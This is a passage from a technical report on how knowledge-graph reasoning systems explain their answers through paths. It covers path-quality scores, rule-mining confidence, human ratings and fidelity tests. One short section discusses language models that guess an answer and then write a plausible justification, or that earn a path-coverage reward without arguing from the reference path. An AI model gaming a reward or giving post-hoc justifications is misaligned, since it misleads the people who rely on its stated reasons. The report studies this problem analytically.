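It also answers the objection in principle if faithfulness means that the path causes the answer, because an experiment on the trained agent doesn't involve the reward. Shaping may make the policy depend more or less on particular edges, but the only way to find out is to test agents trained with and without it.

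The objection is strongest for faithfulness as a reason. A shaped reward can train an agent to reach entities that the embedding model scores highly, whether or not the route is evidence. The plain reward has a similar problem, because it trains the agent to reach known answers by any route. Shaping may even help, because without it a sound path type loses probability whenever it leads to a true answer that the graph lacks. So Bhowmik and de Melo's condition is neither necessary for a faithful record nor sufficient for a faithful reason. It is still unclear whether shaping makes an agent's reasons better or worse. Bhowmik and de Melo measured only accuracy when they compared results with and without shaping, and Jiang and colleagues' lower path scores could come from shaping, dropout or both.

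### A bad path followed and a good path ignored

If MINERVA walks through McCain and displays that path, the explanation accurately shows the bad reason it used, and a user who sees it learns that the answer was right by luck. If a designer displayed the Honolulu path instead, the explanation would give a good reason that the model didn't use, and it would hide the agent's fault.

Walking agents are prone to following bad paths, but they have to follow a path to reach an answer. Language models write both their reasoning and their answer as text, so they can arrive at an answer first and find a path later. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that rewarding only the answer encourages this, since a model can easily guess the answer and then write a plausible justification.

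Adding a reward for the path doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Repair Before Reinforce* measures agreement with a reference path by coverage:

coverage = (words from the path's entity names that appear in the reasoning) / (all words in those names)

The model earns this reward for naming the right entities only if its answer is also correct. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar measure and penalizes repetition to stop models from inflating their scores. But suppose the reference path runs from Ana through Orbis to France, and a model writes that Ana was born in Lille, that Lille is in France, and that she works for Orbis. It has named all three entities and earns full coverage, although its only argument for France is her birthplace.

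A similar problem can arise at a later stage in Gao and colleagues' system. Their trained model proposes path types, a program retrieves the entities they lead to, and a separate language model, GPT-4o, receives this evidence and writes the answer. Better training of the path-proposing model can supply GPT-4o with the Honolulu path, but GPT-4o may have already learned where Obama was born and could answer Hawaii without using the path.

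## Scores for the quality of a path

Developers need a score for path quality to reward an agent for following good paths, and designers can use such scores to choose which path to display. The existing scores measure very different properties, from how highly the policy ranks a path to how rare the path's entities are.

### The model's own probability

A walking agent supplies one score without further work, the probability that its policy gives to the whole path:

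S(path) = π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_k)

Here π(a_t) is the probability of the edge taken at step t. For Ana, the path through her birthplace scores 0.36 and the path through her employer scores 0.35. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues object in *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs* (2022) that choosing the displayed path by this score, as PGPR does, doesn't necessarily give users a good explanation.

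Path probability is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to each edge on the path, relative to the other edges at the same entity. A step with no alternatives, such as the one from Spanish to Spain in the small Ana graph, therefore gets a probability of 1, however weak it is as evidence. Because no step's probability exceeds 1, long paths tend to score lower than short ones.

### Length and diversity in DeepPath

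DeepPath's agent searches for path types that connect known pairs of entities. When a search succeeds, Xiong and colleagues reward it with a weighted sum of three terms:

R = λ₁ × r_global + λ₂ × r_efficiency + λ₃ × r_diversity

- r_global is 1 because the path reached the target.
- r_efficiency is 1 divided by the number of steps.
- r_diversity is −(1/|F|) × Σ cos(p, p_i), where F is the set of paths already found, and p and p_i are the vectors of the new path and of each earlier one.

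Xiong and colleagues reward short paths because they observed that these tend to be more reliable evidence. Ana's two-step paths to France, one through her employer and one through her birthplace, both score 0.5 for efficiency, and the four-step path through her language scores 0.25. The efficiency term thus penalizes a poor path, but it can't distinguish between the two shorter ones.

The diversity term compares paths by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A path's vector is the sum of its relations' vectors. Suppose "employed by" is (2, 0), "born in" is (0, 2), and "based in" and "located in" are both (1, 1). The employer path type has the vector (3, 1) and the birthplace path type has (1, 3), so their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. If the agent has found only the employer path type, the birthplace path type scores −0.6,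 and finding the employer path type again would score −1.

If the agent had found the two in the opposite order, the employer path type would have received the −0.6. The term measures how much a path adds to those already found, rather than how good the path is. This suits DeepPath, which uses path types as separate pieces of evidence and gains little from near-duplicates. But adding the relation vectors ignores their order, so ⟨parent of, married to⟩ and ⟨married to, parent of⟩ get the same vector, although the first leads to a child's spouse and the second to a spouse's child.

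None of the three terms measures whether a path type holds for other pairs. The path from Obama through McCain to Hawaii would receive the full r_global.

### How often a rule holds

Programs that mine rules from a graph score a path type by counting. An influential one is AMIE, which Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013) introduced in *AMIE*. Its basic count is support, the number of distinct entity pairs that the path type joins and for which the predicted relation is also in the graph. If Ana had jobs at two companies based in France, she and France would still count as one pair. Two ratios follow:

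confidence = support / (pairs that the path type joins)

head coverage = support / (pairs that the predicted relation joins)

Suppose a larger version of Ana's graph contains 300 "works in" triples. The birthplace rule, that people work in the country where they were born, applies to 200 person-country pairs, of which 120 have a matching "works in" triple. The employer rule, that people work in the country where their employer is based, applies to 90 pairs, of which 81 have a matching triple.

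| Measure | Birthplace rule | Employer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 120 | 81 |
| Confidence | 120/200 = 0.6 | 81/90 = 0.9 |
| Head coverage | 120/300 = 0.4 | 81/300 = 0.27 |

The birthplace rule accounts for more of the known facts, but the employer rule is wrong less often. Confidence is more useful to a curator judging a single prediction, while head coverage helps a program decide which rules to keep. According to the survey *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024), AMIE discards rules with a head coverage below 1% and by default also requires a confidence of at least 10%. AMIE can therefore keep a rule that fails for nine pairs in ten.

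Confidence is a property of the path type, so every path of that type gets the same score. If Orbis had posted Ana to Spain, the path through Orbis would still score 0.9. Confidence also doesn't account for how common the answer is. In a graph where 95% of people work in France, a path type that leads everyone to France through some irrelevant fact has a confidence of 0.95.

### Correcting for missing facts

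The birthplace rule fails for 80 pairs, but some of these may be true facts that the graph lacks. Ordinary confidence treats them all as errors. This is a drawback for link prediction, because correctly predicting missing facts lowers a rule's confidence.

*Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024) gives a general formula that shows where the choice lies:

confidence = support / (support + counterexamples)

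Under the closed-world assumption, every predicted triple missing from the graph is a counterexample. A missing triple is never a counterexample under a strict open-world assumption, so every rule with any support would have a confidence of 1.

Galárraga and colleagues take a position between these, which they call the partial completeness assumption (PCA). If the graph records at least one country where a person works, they assume that it records all of them. A missing triple is then a counterexample only for people with a recorded workplace:

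PCA confidence = support / (pairs that the path type joins and whose head entity has at least one recorded answer)

Suppose 40 of the 80 people for whom the birthplace rule fails have no recorded workplace. AMIE leaves them out, which raises the rule's confidence from 0.6 to 120/160 = 0.75. The employer rule's confidence stays at 0.9 if all nine people for whom it fails have a recorded workplace in another country. But if 70 of the 80 had no recorded workplace, the birthplace rule's confidence would be 120/130 = 0.92, higher than the employer rule's. The order of the two rules can depend on which facts the graph's editors happened to enter.

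The assumption works well for relations with one answer per entity, such as date of birth, but badly for languages, since a person can speak several. The graph lists Spanish for Ana, so AMIE would count the prediction that she speaks French as false, even if she does. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* notes that other indicators of completeness may be more accurate in some cases.

To test PCA confidence, Galárraga and colleagues mined rules from an older version of the knowledge graph YAGO and kept only the predictions not already in it. They looked for these in a newer version and checked samples of the rest against Wikipedia. PCA confidence was better than ordinary confidence at identifying rules that made correct new predictions. But *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* reports that only 30% to 40% of the rules' predictions were correct. A rule's confidence on recorded facts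 can therefore be a poor estimate of how often its new predictions are true.

These measures are still in use. *Rule2Text* (2025), a system that explains mined rules in ordinary language, uses a 2024 version of AMIE that reports support, head coverage and confidence. *ChatRule* (2023), which mines rules with a language model, ranks them by the same measures plus PCA confidence. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses rule confidence as a cheaper, less accurate substitute for human ratings of paths.

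### When probability and confidence disagree

The agent displayed the path through Ana's birthplace because it was slightly more probable than the path through her employer. Rule confidence is higher for the employer path, at 0.9 compared with 0.6 for the birthplace path. Both scores can be correct, since path probability describes the policy and rule confidence describes the graph.

Displaying the birthplace path with its confidence of 0.6 would be more informative than displaying the employer path, which has a higher confidence. The curator would see both the route the agent took and how weak it is as evidence. The employer path would give her a better argument for France, but under MINERVA's rule it contributed nothing to France's score, so she would learn nothing from it about the policy's reliance on birthplaces.

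### Recency, popularity and variety

Balloccu and colleagues score recommenders' explanations on properties that users might care about. A typical explanation is that a viewer may like a film because its director also made a film the viewer has already watched. It contains a past interaction (watching the earlier film), a shared entity (the director) and a relation that leads to the recommended film.

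Their recency score depends on when the past interaction took place. With a user's interactions in order of time, it is

recency(i) = (1 − β) × recency(i − 1) + β × t_i

where t_i is the time of interaction i and β is a setting between 0 and 1. The first interaction's score is simply its time. Balloccu and colleagues then rescale each user's scores to run from 0 to 1. If someone watched films on days 0, 100 and 300 and β is 0.5, the formula gives 0, 50 and 175, which become 0, 0.29 and 1. An explanation that mentions the second film therefore scores 0.29.

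The popularity score applies the same formula to shared entities of one kind, such as directors, in order of how many edges they have. The variety score applies to a whole list of k recommendations:

variety = (different kinds of explanation in the list) / min(k, possible kinds)

Only the last relation in a path determines its kind of explanation, so paths ending in "directed by" and "starring" count as two kinds. On film data, PGPR's average variety was 0.12 for lists of ten, so most lists used only one kind of explanation.

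Balloccu and colleagues surveyed 104 people about these properties. About 65% preferred an explanation based on a recent interaction, and 7% preferred an older one. On variety, 70% preferred the list with more kinds of explanation. On popularity, 40% preferred a popular shared entity, 24% preferred an unpopular one, and 36% were indifferent. A well-known actor makes an explanation easier to understand, while an obscure one may teach the user something. Balloccu and colleagues therefore let the platform choose whether to aim for high or low popularity, so a higher popularity score isn't always better.

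They propose two ways to improve the scores after a recommender has done its work. One keeps the recommended products but displays the path with the best score for each, instead of the most probable path. The other also changes the order of the products. For the first place in the list, it picks the product with the highest value of

(1 − α) × relevance + α × path score

where relevance is the recommender's own score for the product and α sets the weight of the explanation. Suppose film A has a relevance of 0.80 and a path with a recency of 0.2, while film B has 0.75 and 0.9. With α at 0.1, A gets 0.74 and B gets 0.765, so B moves ahead of A.

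This second method raised PGPR's average recency on film data from 0.43 to 0.88, while the ranking score NDCG went from 0.33 to 0.34. On music data, recency rose from 0.56 to 0.93, and NDCG stayed at 0.14. A platform can evidently make its explanations much more recent without making its recommendations noticeably better or worse.

The two methods affect faithfulness differently. If the platform changes only the displayed path, the user still sees a route that the search found, but the platform chose it for how well it presents the recommendation. If the platform also reorders the products, the path's score helps determine the ranking. Film B then comes first partly because the viewer watched a related film recently. The explanation mentions that film but not that the viewing date mattered, so the user will probably assume that the connection between the films was the only reason.

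*Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* extends the approach by also optimizing these properties during training. None of the scores measures whether the recommender relied on the path. The survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* lists the lack of a common standard for verifying faithfulness as one of the field's unsolved problems.

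### Rare entities in biomedical paths

A path can be true but too uninformative to be useful to a scientist. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* gives the example of sunitinib, a drug for renal cancer. One path runs from sunitinib to "antineoplastic agent" (a cancer drug), then to cancer, and then to renal cancer. Every step is correct, but the path shows only that a cancer drug treats a cancer.

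REx, the walking agent presented in that paper, favours paths through more specific entities. It measures how specific an entity v is by its information content:

IC(v) = −log(edges at v / triples in the graph)

An entity with few edges has a high information content. An edge's score is the average information content of its two entities, and a path's relevance is the average score of its edges. The agent's reward is relevance multiplied by "fidelity", which here is 1 if the path reaches the disease and 0 if it doesn't.

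Suppose the graph has a million triples, sunitinib has 100 edges, renal cancer has 1,000, and "antineoplastic agent" and cancer have 10,000 each. With base-10 logarithms, their information contents are 4, 3, 2 and 2. The three edges of the vague path score 3, 2 and 2.5, so its relevance is 2.5. A path from sunitinib to renal cancer through a gene with 100 edges scores 4 and 3.5 on its two edges, so its relevance is 3.75.

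The formula measures rarity, which isn't the same as scientific value. A gene may have few edges because it has a narrow function or because nobody has studied it much. A graph may also split one concept into several nearly identical entities, each with only some of the edges. To correct for such bias, one variant of REx groups similar entities and counts the edges of the whole group. On the biomedical graph Hetionet, this lowered MRR from 0.391 to 0.370. Counting the group's edges separately for each relation raised it to 0.427.

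When the developers removed relevance from the reward, MRR fell from 0.427 to 0.392 on Hetionet and from 0.278 to 0.244 on a second graph, OREGANO. It stayed at 0.376 on a third, PrimeKG. MRR measures only how highly the agent ranks the right disease, but the developers interpret the drops as evidence that relevance is crucial for finding scientifically valid explanations. A comparison with an earlier study's list of drug mechanisms is better evidence of validity. Of the 12 path types REx found, 8 matched the list.

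To build its finished explanation, REx keeps the path with the highest information content for each path type, even if the policy gave another path a higher probability. It then merges these paths into one diagram and adds the most specific category that covers each pair of neighbouring entities. These categories may help a biologist understand the diagram, but the agent did not necessarily pass through them on its way to the disease.

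### A language model as grader

Developers can also ask a language model to grade a path. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GraphWalker* while preparing training data for a language model that answers questions by exploring a graph. They generated paths by random walks and had one model write a question for each path. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then gave each pair separate scores from 0 to 10 for the path's quality, the path's relevance to the question, and the question's clarity.

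The instructions for path quality define the grades as follows:

| Grade | Path |
|---|---|
| 10 | complete, valid and as direct as possible |
| 8–9 | complete and valid, with a minor inefficiency or ambiguity |
| 6–7 | mostly complete, with some inefficiency or a minor fault |
| 4–5 | missing entities, some invalid relations or several ambiguities |
| 1–3 | circular, or with several invalid relations or critical gaps |
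| 0 | no valid chain |

Xu and colleagues discarded pairs whose average over the three scales was below 9, so a path with a grade of 7 can still pass if the other two grades are 10. Before any reinforcement learning, the model answered 68.3% of CWQ questions correctly with the filter and 46.2% without it. On WebQSP, it answered 82.0% correctly with the filter and 55.6% without it. The grades are therefore useful for selecting training data, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of path quality from that of the other two scales.

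A language model can detect a pointless detour or a relation that doesn't fit the question, which counting edges can't do. But the model grading the path receives only the path and the question, and is instructed to return a number without reasons. There was also no prediction to explain here, because a random walk produced each path before anyone wrote the question.

The same scale would be a poor test of whether a model's explanations are faithful. If an agent explores a dead end, turns back and then finds the answer, an accurate account of its search would lose points for inefficiency, and a version that left out the dead end would score higher.

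One of Xu and colleagues' own examples shows a different gap, between the path and the model's answer. They asked a partly trained version of their model for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The model found a path from the series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then to Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and wrote that this was correct, but then answered "St. Louis Cardinals". A grader given only the question and the path would have no reason to lower the path's score.

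### What the scores need from the model

A researcher can compute all these scores except path probability without knowing how the model reached its prediction. Length, rule confidence and information content require only the path and the graph. Recency also requires the user's history, and variety requires the other explanations in the list. DeepPath's diversity term uses relation vectors and the paths already found, but not the calculation that ranks the answers. A path would therefore get the same scores on these measures whether a walking agent had followed it or a program had attached it to a black box's prediction.

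Path probability is different because the policy assigns it, so another policy would give the same path a different probability. Agents like MINERVA also use it to rank answers, while PGPR uses it only to choose which path to display.

A high path probability doesn't show that the answer depended on the path. For example, deleting the edge from Ana to Lille raised France's score. Fidelity scores test for this dependence directly by comparing the model's output before and after such a change. Path probability also doesn't show why the policy preferred an edge, because it doesn't separate the relation's influence from the entity's.

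Even as a measure of preference, path probability depends on how far apart the policy sets the probabilities of its options. Suppose training had doubled the score of every edge before the softmax. The policy would rank the edges at each entity in the same order, but their probabilities would be further apart. At Ana, the edges to her employer and birthplace would get 0.60 and 0.38. The edge from Orbis to France would get 0.84, and the edge from Lille to France 0.99. The employer path would then score 0.50 and the birthplace path 0.38, so the agent would display the employer path. The answer would still be France, but the user would see a different explanation.

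## How reasonable people find the paths

Researchers can also ask people whether a path is a good reason for an answer. Developers of walking agents had mostly backed their claims of interpretability with a few chosen examples, so Lv and colleagues labelled paths by hand on a large scale and found more than 60% of them unreasonable.

One example is the query (Chuck Connors, manner of death, ?). A model reached the correct answer, natural causes, like this:

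Chuck Connors → place of death → Los Angeles → place of birth⁻¹ → Jack Kemp → manner of death → natural causes

Connors died in the city where Kemp was born, which has no bearing on how Connors died. The path reaches the right answer because natural causes are the most common manner of death, so a path through almost any other dead person is likely to give the same answer. Lv and colleagues accept a path of similar shape as an explanation of why Bob Seger plays the piano. It runs from Seger to his occupation, pianist, then to Beethoven, another pianist, and on to Beethoven's instrument. Going through Beethoven is not a problem here, because people who share Seger's occupation probably share his instrument.

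### From 16 million paths to 96,019 rules

Lv and colleagues' benchmark, BIMR, uses a graph called WD15K, which has 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 triples. Most of its entities come from FB15K-237, but its relations come from Wikidata because Wikidata's are easier to read. Lv and colleagues set aside 5% of the triples for testing and added inverse edges to the training graph. They then searched the training graph for every path of up to three steps from the head to the tail of each test triple, and found about 16 million.

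Nobody can rate that many paths by hand. Lv and colleagues assumed that a path's reasonableness depends mostly on its relations, so they gave each path the score of its rule:

S(path) ≈ S(rule)

This left 96,019 rules to score. To reduce the work further, they mined rules from the training graph with AnyBURL, the program that also supplies RuleGuider's rules. They divided the 96,019 rules into three groups and had experts rate 500 from each:

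| Group | Rules | Paths | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined, confidence of at least 0.01 | 15,458 | 14.8 million | 0.216 |
| Mined, lower confidence | 5,534 | 0.7 million | 0.005 |
| Not mined | 75,027 | 0.8 million | 0.069 |

Only the first group went to annotators for full labelling. Every other rule received the average of its group.

Annotators rated up to ten real paths for each rule in the first group, 102,694 paths in total. They rated each path reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and a rule's score is the average of its paths' scores. Lv and colleagues also tried two and four options, but the labels were less accurate.

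The rule that a musician plays the instrument used in their occupation scored 0.9. The rule that a film's cast includes its producer's spouse scored 0, although it correctly places Julie Andrews in two films that her husband produced.

### Path recall, local and global interpretability

BIMR gives a model three scores. Path recall (PR) is the share of test triples for which the model finds at least one path to the correct tail. Local interpretability (LI) is the average rating of those paths, using the path that the model itself scores highest for each triple. Global interpretability (GI) combines the two:

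PR = (test triples with a path to the correct tail) / (all test triples)

LI = (sum of S(p) over the triples with a path) / (number of triples with a path)

GI = PR × LI

GI is therefore the average rating over all test triples, where a triple counts as 0 if the model finds no path for it. In this report's terms, all three scores concern how plausible the paths are.

The next table gives selected results, multiplied by 100. AMIE+ is a later version of the rule miner AMIE, and NeuralLP is a neural network that learns rules. The last column gives GI when people rated a sample of each model's own paths directly. The upper bound comes from choosing the highest-rated path for every test triple.

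| Model | Hits@1 | PR | LI | GI | GI, rated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 29.1 |
| RuleGuider | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| AMIE+ | 30.2 | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 26.5 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Upper bound | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

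NeuralLP has the highest LI by far because it uses only rules with high confidence. For about 90% of test triples, none of its rules matches a real path to the answer. Its GI is the share of triples with a matching path (0.102) multiplied by its LI (0.804), which is only 0.082.

RuleGuider, the best walking agent, scored 51.7% below the upper bound. Even the upper bound is well short of 100 because many facts have no fully reasonable path in the graph. The rules for the relations manner of death, cause of death and place of burial have some of the lowest average ratings.

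AnyBURL had the highest GI of all the models. It ranks an entity by the confidence of the best rule that reaches it, so a user can see both the path and the number that determined the rank. Its path is also closer to the model's real reason than a walking agent's path is, because AnyBURL chooses rules by how often they hold. The path still may not be sensible, since a rule like the one that led from Connors to Kemp can have high confidence simply because most people in the graph died of natural causes. XG4Repo, a system that looks for new uses of existing drugs, uses AnyBURL's rules as the starting point for its own, according to *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion*.

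Lv and colleagues conclude that rule-based models are more interpretable than walking agents, but their direct ratings support this less strongly than the benchmark does. They sampled 300 paths to correct answers from each model and mixed them together. Three annotators rated each path, and only paths on which at least two agreed were kept. In these ratings, AMIE+ fell behind both RuleGuider and the agent built by Lin and colleagues.

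Dividing each model's directly rated GI by its path recall gives the average rating of its paths, which is about 36 for both AnyBURL and MINERVA and 34 for RuleGuider. People therefore found AnyBURL's and MINERVA's paths about equally reasonable, and AnyBURL leads almost entirely because it finds paths to more of the correct answers.

### Rule confidence in place of raters

Hand labels exist only for WD15K. For other graphs, Lv and colleagues propose using rule confidence instead. They choose two confidence thresholds that best reproduce a set of human labels. A rule above the higher threshold scores 1, and a rule between the thresholds scores 0.5. Rules below both thresholds score 0, as do rules the miner didn't find.

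They built four such benchmarks with different rule miners and compared the resulting GI scores with the direct ratings. On average, the scores were off by 11.8 points with AnyBURL's rules and by 16.7 to 18.5 points with the other three sets. These errors are large, since the directly rated scores average about 25. The hand-labelled benchmark was off by only 1.8 points.

The errors also favour rule miners. With AnyBURL's rules, AMIE+ scored 23.6 and MINERVA 5.4, a gap of about 18 points. Human raters gave them 26.5 and 25.3, a gap of about 1. This is probably because rule miners tend to find the same rules, while a walking agent often takes paths that match no mined rule. If so, a benchmark of this kind partly measures whether a model agrees with the miner.

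### Ratings that take no account of the model

BIMR scores a path by its rule, regardless of what part the path played in the prediction. A program that attaches paths to finished predictions could therefore reach the upper bound of 63.4 if it were given the correct answers and the ratings. The upper bound measures what such a program could score, since computing it involves no predictive model. The program would score twice as high as the best walking agent, even though it would contain no information about how a model reached an answer.

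Showing a less faithful path can even raise the rating. If the designer of the model that answered the query about Connors replaced the path through Kemp with a more sensible one from another program, the rating would rise.

BIMR also rates many paths that a user would never see. It takes the model's best path to the correct tail, even if the model ranked another entity first. MINERVA found a path to the correct tail for 70.7% of test triples but ranked that tail first for only 37.5%. So at least 47% of its rated paths led to an answer it didn't rank first, and for AnyBURL the figure is 54%.

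Suppose MINERVA wrongly answers that Ana works in Spain. The user sees the path through the Orbis office there, but the benchmark rates the lower-ranked path to France. The path to Spain doesn't affect the score, even though it may be the kind that misleads people.

Path recall also depends on the beam width of the search. Lv and colleagues set it to 512 for the walking agents, four times the usual default, so that a narrow search would not limit recall. A wider beam can raise GI even if the policy, the top answer and the path shown with it stay the same.

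### A later round of ratings

*SQUIRE* (2022) applies the same three-level scale to FB15K-237. The SQUIRE model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it writes out a path one relation or entity at a time. Its developers drew 100 test queries and rated each model's top path to the correct answer, giving a 0 when the model found no such path. Out of a possible 100, SQUIRE scored 20.8, Lin and colleagues' agent 15.6 and MINERVA 12.5.

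Only 7.3% of SQUIRE's paths were fully reasonable, compared with 2.1% for each of the other two models, a difference of about five paths. The developers attribute much of this to the graph, because they found no reasonable path for more than 70% of the queries. A walking agent still has to take some path to reach its answer, so even a perfect policy could not give a reasonable path for most of the queries.

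One path in their examples runs from Arthur Wellesley to the office of prime minister, then to Pierre Trudeau, who also held it, and on to "male". The developers scored it 0 as an explanation of Wellesley's gender. Most prime ministers have been men, so the path is some statistical evidence for the answer, but human raters penalize such paths, as they did with Connors and Kemp.

SQUIRE's paths can also contain edges that the graph lacks. About 15% of its correct top paths had such edges when it trained on the full graph, and 59% did when it trained on a version with a fifth of the triples. Some of these edges are true facts missing from the smaller graph. But a rater who finds a path convincing may be relying on an edge that the model guessed.

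Comparing a path with a reference path is a stricter test than asking people to rate it. Hernandez and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, since agreement with a reference doesn't measure how plausible people find a path. On their small graph of two families, SQUIRE ranked the right answer first for 41% of questions and MINERVA for 94%, but SQUIRE's top paths overlapped more with the reference paths (0.39 compared with 0.28). Lin and colleagues' agent was right for 92% of questions, but its overlap was 0.16, barely above the 0.13 of random walks.

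### Paths made by medical experts

In drug research, a reference path can come from established biology. DrugMechDB, for example, is a database of the mechanisms by which drugs treat diseases. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) says it covers 4,664 drug–disease pairs, which curators compiled by hand from DrugBank, Wikipedia and the research literature. Each mechanism is a small directed graph that starts at the drug and ends at the disease.

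*KGML-xDTD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version to test a system with two separate parts. The first part predicts whether a drug treats a disease. It computes one vector for the drug and one for the disease, using the graph and their names, and passes both to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The second part is an agent that walks the graph looking for paths from the drug to the disease. One of its paths suggests that the drug entinostat might help with Huntington's disease because it makes the gene HDAC1 less active. HDAC1 interacts with the protein histone H4, which the graph links to the disease.

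The system's graph has about 3.7 million nodes and 18 million edges. Ma and colleagues counted a three-step path as correct if all four entities appear in the expert mechanism for that pair. Of the 3,327 pairs in DrugMechDB, only 472 had such a path in the graph. They attribute the missing paths mainly to gaps in the graph and difficulty matching entities between the two databases. The criterion doesn't check the relations, so a path with the right entities could still misstate how they interact.

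For the pairs in the test set, Ma and colleagues ranked all three-step paths between drug and disease by the agent's score. They compared three agents, including one trained without "demonstration paths", a set of 396,705 biologically likely paths that the full system learns to imitate:

| Expert path ranks in the | Lin and colleagues' agent | Without demonstrations | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
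| top 1 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| top 10 | 4.2% | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| top 100 | 11.8% | 16.0% | 61.3% |

The demonstrations helped a great deal. Even so, the top path matched the expert mechanism in about one of every 17 cases. Some of the paths that didn't match may still be valid, since a drug can act in more than one way and the curators didn't record every route.

The same comparison shows that paths can become much more plausible without any change in their faithfulness. Adding demonstrations raised the share of expert paths in the top ten from 1.7% to 19.3%, but the predictions these paths are meant to explain still came from the same random forest, which doesn't use the agent's paths. The forest does influence the agent during training, because its predictions help set the reward for reaching a disease. The paths may help in judging whether a treatment makes sense, but they don't record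 how the system came to suggest it.

Newer work avoids missing mechanisms by building the graph from the mechanisms themselves. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) merges DrugMechDB's entries into one graph of 5,128 nodes and 10,064 edges, so the graph contains every expert path. But each entity has only two outgoing edges on average, which makes the expert path much easier to find. The study therefore also uses a larger biological graph, where entities average 31 outgoing edges.

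### Clinicians judging predictions

An expert who sees a path usually has to decide whether to believe the prediction. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) studied this decision with TxGNN, a graph neural network that ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases. TxGNN computes its predictions from vectors. A separate module, the Explainer, then gives each edge an importance between 0 and 1 and uses these values to build paths between the drug and the disease.

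Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each assessed 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. They made 192 judgements in total, some with the paths and some without. With the paths, accuracy rose by 46% (p = 0.044) and confidence by 49% (p = 0.004), but participants took longer to decide. Eleven of the twelve participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

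The gain in accuracy could mean that the paths helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, or that they made people more willing to accept any prediction. Someone who accepts half of the 16 predictions at random will be right 50% of the time on average. Someone who accepts all of them will be right 75% of the time, a relative gain of 50% with no better judgement. Only the four incorrect predictions could separate these two effects, and four is a small number. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one.

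The comparison also does not show whether the paths have to come from TxGNN to help. Participants saw predictions either with paths or without them, so convincing paths from a program with no access to TxGNN might have helped them just as much. A third condition with such paths would test this, but even if one kind of path helped more, that might only be because it was more informative.

Huang and colleagues tested separately, without human raters, whether TxGNN's predictions depend on the edges that the Explainer marks as important. When they kept only the edges with an importance above 0.5, about 15% of the graph, TxGNN's accuracy score barely fell, from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the remaining 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is evidence that the predictions do depend on the important edges. But 15% of a graph with 8 million edges is about 1.2 million edges, and a clinician sees only a few of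 them. The test provides little evidence about whether TxGNN's prediction for one drug and one disease depends on the particular path on the screen.

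## Tests of whether the model used the path

Human ratings and rule confidence measure how good a path is, not whether the model needed it. A researcher has to change the path and run the model again to find that out. A path is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only the path is kept. Both tests concern causal faithfulness, meaning whether the path causes the prediction.

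Many studies replace these yes-or-no results with fidelity scores, which measure how much the model's score changes. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* averages two of them over many predictions. Fidelity+ is the size of the change when the explanation is removed, and Fidelity− is the size of the change when only the explanation is kept. These are the absolute values of comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score, so a removal that raises the model's score counts as much as one that lowers it by the same amount. A good explanation should have a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

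### Deleting Ana's birthplace

Deleting Ana's birthplace edge raised the walking agent's score for France from 0.36 to 0.58, because softmax moved probability to the path through her employer. The agent had used the displayed path, but France was still the top answer without it, so the path was not necessary for that answer.

The table adds the results of other changes, calculated in the same way:

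| Change to the graph | France | Spain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.15 | France |
| Remove Ana's birthplace edge | 0.58 | 0.25 | France |
| Remove Ana's employer edge | 0.72 | 0.20 | France |
| Remove both edges | 0 | 1.00 | Spain |
| Keep only the birthplace path | 1.00 | 0 | France |
| Keep only the employer path | 1.00 | 0 | France |

When several paths lead to the same answer, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, even though removing all of them would change it. Failing this necessity test shows only that the agent had a substitute, not that it ignored the removed path.

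Both paths are sufficient, but we learn little about the policy from this. If the graph contains only one path, a walking agent has to follow it, so even an agent that chose its edges at random would pass the sufficiency test.

The fidelity scores are misleading here because together they rank the employer path above the birthplace path, even though the employer path contributed nothing to France's original score. Removing the birthplace path raises France's score by 0.22, and removing the employer path raises it by 0.36. Fidelity+ measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it is higher for the employer path. Fidelity− is 0.64 for both.

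The researcher could avoid the rescaling by leaving the graph unchanged and making the search discard the birthplace path. France's score would then fall from 0.36 to the employer path's 0.35, so the birthplace path added 0.01 beyond its best substitute.

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, describe the same difficulty for embedding models. Suppose a model predicts that Barack Obama's nationality is American. Removing the fact that he was president of the USA will probably not change the prediction, because his membership of the 109th Congress still supports it. Rossi and colleagues conclude that an explanation should include all the evidence the model relies on.

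### Removing facts before or after training

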